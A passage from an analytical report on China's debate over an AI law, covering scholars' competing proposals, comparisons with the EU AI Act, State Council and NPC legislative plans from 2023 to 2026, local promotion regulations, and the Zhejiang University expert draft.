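3. how the present rules and regulators perform

These conditions are sensible, but Zhi sets no threshold for meeting them. AI will still be changing in five years, so an opponent of legislation could always say the first is unmet. In the meantime, Zhi proposes a legislative programme for the next three to five years, with clear rules on training data and data ownership, firmer lines of liability, and a higher legal rank for the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment. Zhi agrees with Zhou Hui that some important AI rules rank too low.

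### Europe as a model and a warning

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems into four levels of risk, from banned uses to those with almost no duties. Chinese scholars draw opposite lessons from it. Cheng reads it as support for a lighter law, because most of its duties fall only on high-risk systems. Han would copy its exemption for personal use and its reach over foreign firms, but thinks its focus on market entry is too narrow, because Han would also regulate development before a product reaches the market.

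Xu and Zhang Limei give the most detailed warning against following the EU's approach. The EU needed one law partly to stop its 27 member states from making conflicting rules, and separate laws for each sector would have been very slow to negotiate. China has one national legislature and can pass sector rules faster, which is a good argument against copying the form of the EU's law. They also think the EU can accept strict rules because it mainly imports AI, while China is trying to catch up with the United States. They fear that the EU's ban on subliminal manipulation could cover ordinary shopping recommendations, but this is unlikely because the ban applies only to manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

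Wang Tianfan (2024), in *人工智能监管的路径选择* ("Choosing a path for AI regulation"), adds practical problems, such as the difficulty of writing technical standards and the cost to firms and regulators. Wang Tianfan and the other two scholars recommend nearly the same approach, with some common rules for all AI and further rules for each field. But Xu and Zhang Limei, although they reject a pure promotion law, still say that Chinese legislation should mainly encourage industry, so in practice their middle position leans towards promotion.

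### Scholars who reject the choice

Yang Jianjun wants safety and development to carry equal weight. Yang argues that they support each other, because safety allows AI to keep developing and AI improves public safety by helping with disaster warnings and policing. This is true of many measures, but it doesn't help a legislator when the two aims conflict, as when a long but useful safety test delays a useful product.

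Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024), in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* ("Choosing a model for China's AI legislation"), propose a basic AI law supplemented by two more specific statutes, a promotion law and a technical standards law. Each statute would have a clearer purpose, but the legislature would have to keep all three consistent.

Wang Yi proposes making trust the purpose of an AI law, as a way to unite safety, efficiency and innovation. Without trust, Wang argues, firms spend heavily on sealing off their data, users avoid new services, and regulators resort to strict prior approval. Law can build trust by setting out what people can expect and how they can get redress. Wang therefore wants one dedicated law whose opening article states the goal of a trustworthy order for the use of AI. Regulators would measure users' trust, among other things, and supervise trusted firms more lightly.

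The explanation of why distrust is harmful is persuasive. But Wang Yi's detailed rules bring back the choice between promoting industry and managing risk. High-risk algorithms would face compulsory filing and a substantive review, which is close to a permit, and someone must still decide which algorithms count as high-risk. Surveys are also a risky guide to how strictly to supervise a firm, because people can trust an unsafe product. Wang Yi's binding minimum safety rules would limit that danger, but they are an ordinary form of risk management.

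Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), objects to letting "risk anxiety" guide the law. Sun separates what a system can do from how well it understands and judges, and thinks danger arises when a capable system with poor judgment gets a task that needs judgment. Sun therefore argues that courts and schools should put human judgment before efficiency, while industry and media could put efficiency first, within limits. Sun also says the public commits a fallacy by fearing that bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence will all arrive together, because a combination of events is less likely than any one of them. That is true, but a legislator also needs to consider the chance that at least one of these harms occurs. If five independent harms each had a 20% chance, all five would occur about three times in 10,000, but at least one would occur about 67% of the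 time.

### Agreement and disagreement at Beihang

The eight contributors to the Beihang collection all support an AI law, and none argues for waiting. Their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars as a whole think, because Zhou Hui led one academic draft and at least four others, Zhang Linghan, Yang, Cheng and Han, had worked on the other.

Within this group, Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui agree on much, including state support for the industry and lighter liability for firms that have taken proper care. They disagree mostly about how officials should identify the systems that need more control.

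| Question | Zhang Linghan | Zhou Hui | Another contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting systems by risk | Grades that officials adjust as technology changes | A negative list, to keep duties predictable | Cheng: weigh use, capability and number of users |
| Scientific research | Exempt | Permit if on the list, otherwise no filing | Han: exempt unless it leads to a product or service |
| Who supervises | An AI authority sets and updates the grades | One AI authority with defined duties | Cheng: leave room for later reform |

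The difference could matter most for research. Under Zhou Hui's plan, a university laboratory working on a listed technology would need a permit. Han would exempt the laboratory from the law, because risk assessments and data-quality duties could slow basic science.

### How positions moved after 2024

In a December 2025 article in Legal Daily, Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for progress on a law to promote AI's "healthy development". The article revived the debate, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The phrase suits both camps because "development" suggests promotion and "healthy" leaves room for control.

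By then, Zhou Hui was using the language of risk. Cao's January 2026 article quotes Zhou calling a sound legal framework a "safety valve", without which AI's potential could become a danger. Wang Yi also draws on a late-2025 article by Zhou to propose liability that becomes stricter as a system gets closer to public use. At the design stage, developers would have to prove they were not at fault. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would mainly apply once the public was using the system. That would be heavier than the Model Law's original rule.

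Zhang Linghan's emphasis moved the other way, towards smaller steps. In April 2026 Zhang wrote that good governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on the capacity to respond to new risks. The shift was only partial, because Zhang still expected China to move towards a more comprehensive legal framework, and the 2024 article had already proposed improving the law gradually. The 2026 piece was also written for international readers and mainly describes what China had done.

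By July, two scholars speaking to the same Legal Daily reporter meant different things by an AI law. Zhi wanted to fill particular gaps first. Dai Xin of Peking University wanted legislators to concentrate on an overall framework that would name the social values everyone in the industry must consider, and settle which body decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

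## The AI law in official plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. In May 2026 it called for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation. The NPC Standing Committee, by contrast, hardly changed its wording on the subject between 2024 and 2026. Neither body had published an official draft by early November 2026.

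### The wording, plan by plan

The State Council (2023) released its plan for that year on 6 June. The annex lists the AI law among 34 bills that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" to the legislature, none with a named drafter. It names a drafting body for each of the 17 other bills, which were due to go to the legislature. Two days later, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the legislature would receive the draft that year, which the State Council had not promised.

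The draft AI law was again on the preparatory list in the State Council's 2024 legislative plan, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), a State Council notice, dates the plan's release to 9 May.

The Standing Committee used vaguer wording. Its leaders finalised the 2024 plan in April, before the State Council's came out. They put AI at the end of the preparatory projects, in a group of subjects with no bill attached. The "parties concerned" were to hurry with research and drafting, and the committee would schedule a review if circumstances allowed. The 2025 and 2026 plans repeat this almost word for word. The online subject listed beside AI did change, from internet governance in 2024 to unlawful conduct online in 2025 and online violence in 2026.

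In its 2025 legislative plan, the State Council cut its discussion of AI to one sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture (General Office of the State Council, 2025). The plan's annex lists no AI law among the 16 bills for submission or the 25 in preparation.

Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both 2026 plans came out on 11 May. The State Council's new wording, quoted in Legal Daily, added "comprehensive" and "accelerate" to the 2025 phrase. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council also wanted faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI. The State Council's plan therefore gives some support both to scholars who want one law and to those who want separate rules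 first.

| Plan | Wording on AI | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| State Council 2023 | "Draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案) | Bills in preparation |
| State Council 2024 | Draft artificial intelligence law | Bills in preparation |
| Standing Committee 2024 | "Healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展) | Preparatory subjects, review if circumstances allow |
| State Council 2025 | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作) | One sentence in the text, no bill in the annex |
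| Standing Committee 2025 | Same phrase as in 2024 | Same as in 2024 |
| State Council 2026 | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法) | Priority in the text |
| Standing Committee 2026 | Same phrase as in 2024 | Same as in 2024 |

### What the 2025 change meant

The change suggests that officials had cooled on a single AI law. Two months earlier, MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) described the legislature as cautious, amid rivalry with the United States and industry calls for growth. The Standing Committee planned to consider 34 bills that year. *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025) reported that it promised only to "intensify research" on AI, the digital economy and big data.

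Better evidence comes from a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who ran the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's legal staff. According to Geopolitechs, Wang said there was no need to exaggerate the risks of early AI, and that China could lose its competitive position by stressing safety too much. Wang recommended working in phases. Officials and courts would first interpret existing law flexibly, for example on whether training a model counts as fair use of copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as China had done with connected vehicles. For urgent problems, the legislature could pass short laws or amend old ones. General AI legislation would cover only basic questions common to the whole field.

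Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. That forecast has held so far.

Another possible explanation is that the State Council, which has to coordinate its plan with the legislature's, simply copied the phrase "healthy development" from the Standing Committee, which had used it a year earlier. The treatment was not unique to AI, since the 2025 plan also gives outbound investment one sentence and no bill. The State Council also told departments to keep studying projects that were not in the plan. The published text is marked as abridged, so it may not contain everything.

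A bill left off a legislative plan may still be under consideration. The State Council included a law on pharmacists in its preparatory list in 2023 and omitted it in 2025, but the Standing Committee named it as a preparatory project in 2026.

The more ordinary explanation accounts for the new phrase, but not for why the State Council removed a title it had used two years in a row. The word "comprehensive", added in 2026, also suggests that the 2025 sentence left open whether there would be one law or several. The evidence best fits a postponement, in which officials kept AI legislation on the agenda but stopped committing to a single statute, much as Wang Hongyu had recommended ten months earlier.

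### What China adopted in the meantime

In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article entered the bill after a first reading in September. Wang Xiang, a spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, described it as a statement of principle, according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Under the article, the state would support basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and AI infrastructure. It would also improve ethical norms, monitor and assess risks, and strengthen safety supervision. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) summed up the aim as "safe and sound development".

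The article therefore both promotes the industry and manages risk but, as Wang Xiang described it, gives firms no specific duties. Its main practical effect may be on regulators. The CAC can now cite a statute that directly mentions AI supervision when it writes rules on AI, though it still could not create a permit.

The Supreme People's Court followed in September 2026 with opinions, which guide judges in applying existing law. They can help developers or injured users by settling how courts treat a dispute, but they cannot fund an industry or set up a licensing system, so they don't replace a law for promoting industry or one for managing risk.

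Local legislatures were busier. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations to promote their AI industries in 2022, and by October 2026 eight more places were preparing their own, according to *AI立法地方探路* ("Local governments explore AI legislation"), an article in Xinhua's weekly magazine Liaowang (2026). Guangzhou was closest to passing one, with a third reading due soon. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached the first reading, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment.

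The new texts all have "promotion" in their titles, but they contain firmer controls than the 2022 regulations. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law told Liaowang that the earlier regulations, written before the public had heard of large models, were mainly meant to help the industry get started. The new drafts bring together national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling. They also keep Shenzhen and Shanghai's approach to risk, under which high-risk uses need a prior assessment and risk warnings, while for other uses firms disclose information beforehand and officials intervene afterwards if necessary.

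Some drafts go beyond the existing national rules. Jiangsu's draft would let people demand an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions in public administration, health care, finance or justice that may affect their interests. The Scholars' Draft contains a similar right.

Hangzhou's draft mostly promotes industry. The city's development and reform commission wrote it, and the public could comment until 27 August 2026, as Huang (2026) reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. The draft has a separate chapter on open source, covering developer communities, licences and foundations. It would also support one-person companies and the trade in tokens, the units AI firms use to measure and bill for their models' work, and give developers some protection from liability over open-source data.

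Fewer provisions deal with managing risk. Algorithm providers would have to assess fairness and explain their systems' basic principles and limits to users. Public bodies that use AI to help make decisions would have to record the whole process. Another provision targets employers who use AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs or to avoid their duties under labour law.

Hangzhou proposes to moderately widen fair use of training data, but a city cannot override national copyright law. People interviewed by Liaowang said that liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross provincial borders still needed national law.

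The local drafts may also weaken Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's argument that China, unlike the EU, does not need a single law to prevent conflicting rules. With ten places regulating AI, a firm operating nationwide could face different risk grades for the same product. The texts are similar for now, so this is mostly a future problem.

### The law's return in 2026

Officials at first promised only research on AI legislation, not a bill. During the annual NPC session in March, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up that research that year, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, made a similar promise for the legislature, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

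After the May plans, vice justice minister Wu Zeng repeated the phrase about comprehensive legislation at a press conference. According to Huanqiu, Wu listed it under scientific and technological innovation, beside legislation on the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft), a placement that suggests an aim of promoting industry.

The State Council discussed AI on 29 June. Xinhua's report of the meeting covers faster research, very large computing clusters, better data and more commercial use, followed by a safety system with different levels of supervision for different risks. It does not mention an AI law, though a short news report is weak evidence of what ministers discussed.

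The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was more direct. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to Securities Times. This brought back the title that the State Council had dropped from its plan in 2025. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Most of Jiang's answer was about innovation and industry, but it also called for risk monitoring, early warnings, emergency response and action on AI's effects on jobs, IT Home reported.

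On 16 September vice justice minister Li Mingzheng said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects that year. Li cited the finance law and the road traffic law as examples of bills that had reached the legislature, according to Qi (2026), in *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*. An AI bill from the government would normally go through the same review. Li did not give a full list, but a finished AI bill would have been an obvious example to include.

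The Communist Party's central cyberspace commission followed on 23 October with a plan for digital development up to 2030. According to Beijing News, the plan called for progress on "basic" legislation for AI, telecoms and several other subjects, but only for more legislative research on driverless vehicles. AI therefore ranked higher than driverless vehicles, but a goal in a plan that runs to 2030 does not imply a bill next year.

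On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC's innovation and high-tech department promised faster "basic and comprehensive" legislation that would draw on China's experience of governing AI, along with separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

The Standing Committee ended a session on 6 November without passing an AI law. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. The only AI decision reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was to ratify an agreement setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

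### Who is writing the bill?

None of these plans or statements names the body drafting the law. The NDRC is a plausible candidate, because it spoke publicly about the law twice in about three months and in July promised to speed it up. It also has experience drafting statutes, since the State Council's 2025 plan assigned it the bills on national development planning and on bidding for contracts. Hangzhou chose its own development and reform commission to write the city's AI regulation, which is weak evidence that the NDRC has the same role nationally.

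Other bodies could also be in charge of drafting the law. The Justice Ministry has spoken about it in the same terms, and the 2025 plan lets the ministry organise the drafting of urgent projects that matter greatly to the Party leadership. The CAC, which serves as the cyberspace commission's office, led work on the main AI rules now in force. In 2024 Geopolitechs described the legislature's staff as responsible for the draft.

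The choice could affect how the law balances promoting industry and managing risk. The NDRC normally handles planning and investment, so a draft it led would probably have strong provisions on computing power, data and industrial use. The CAC would be more likely to build on the filings and assessments it already runs. But Jiang's remarks on risk show that the NDRC does not see the law purely as a way to promote industry, and several agencies would have to agree on any bill before it left the State Council.

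### The Zhejiang University draft

While officials spoke of speeding up legislation, Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three research institutes wrote an expert proposal for an AI law. They published version 1.0 in October 2026. Like the Model Law and the Scholars' Draft, the proposal is not a government bill.

Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces Zhejiang University's proposed AI law through three disputes. In the first, an AI company trains a model on an illustrator's work without permission. The second is over how far a provider is responsible when its language model gives a wrong answer. In the third, a person whose face appears in a fake video needs to collect evidence and enforce their rights. The drafters wanted the law to address all three, and scholars told Caixin that the text has specific provisions to protect users' rights.

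The same scholars said it also responds to firms' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized companies. Cheng Ying's researchers had heard the complaint about duplication by 2024.

Answering such complaints would promote industry by making existing management less burdensome, rather than through the subsidies and computing centres in the earlier drafts. It is also a better reason for a statute, because a statute can settle which agency's assessment counts when several require their own.
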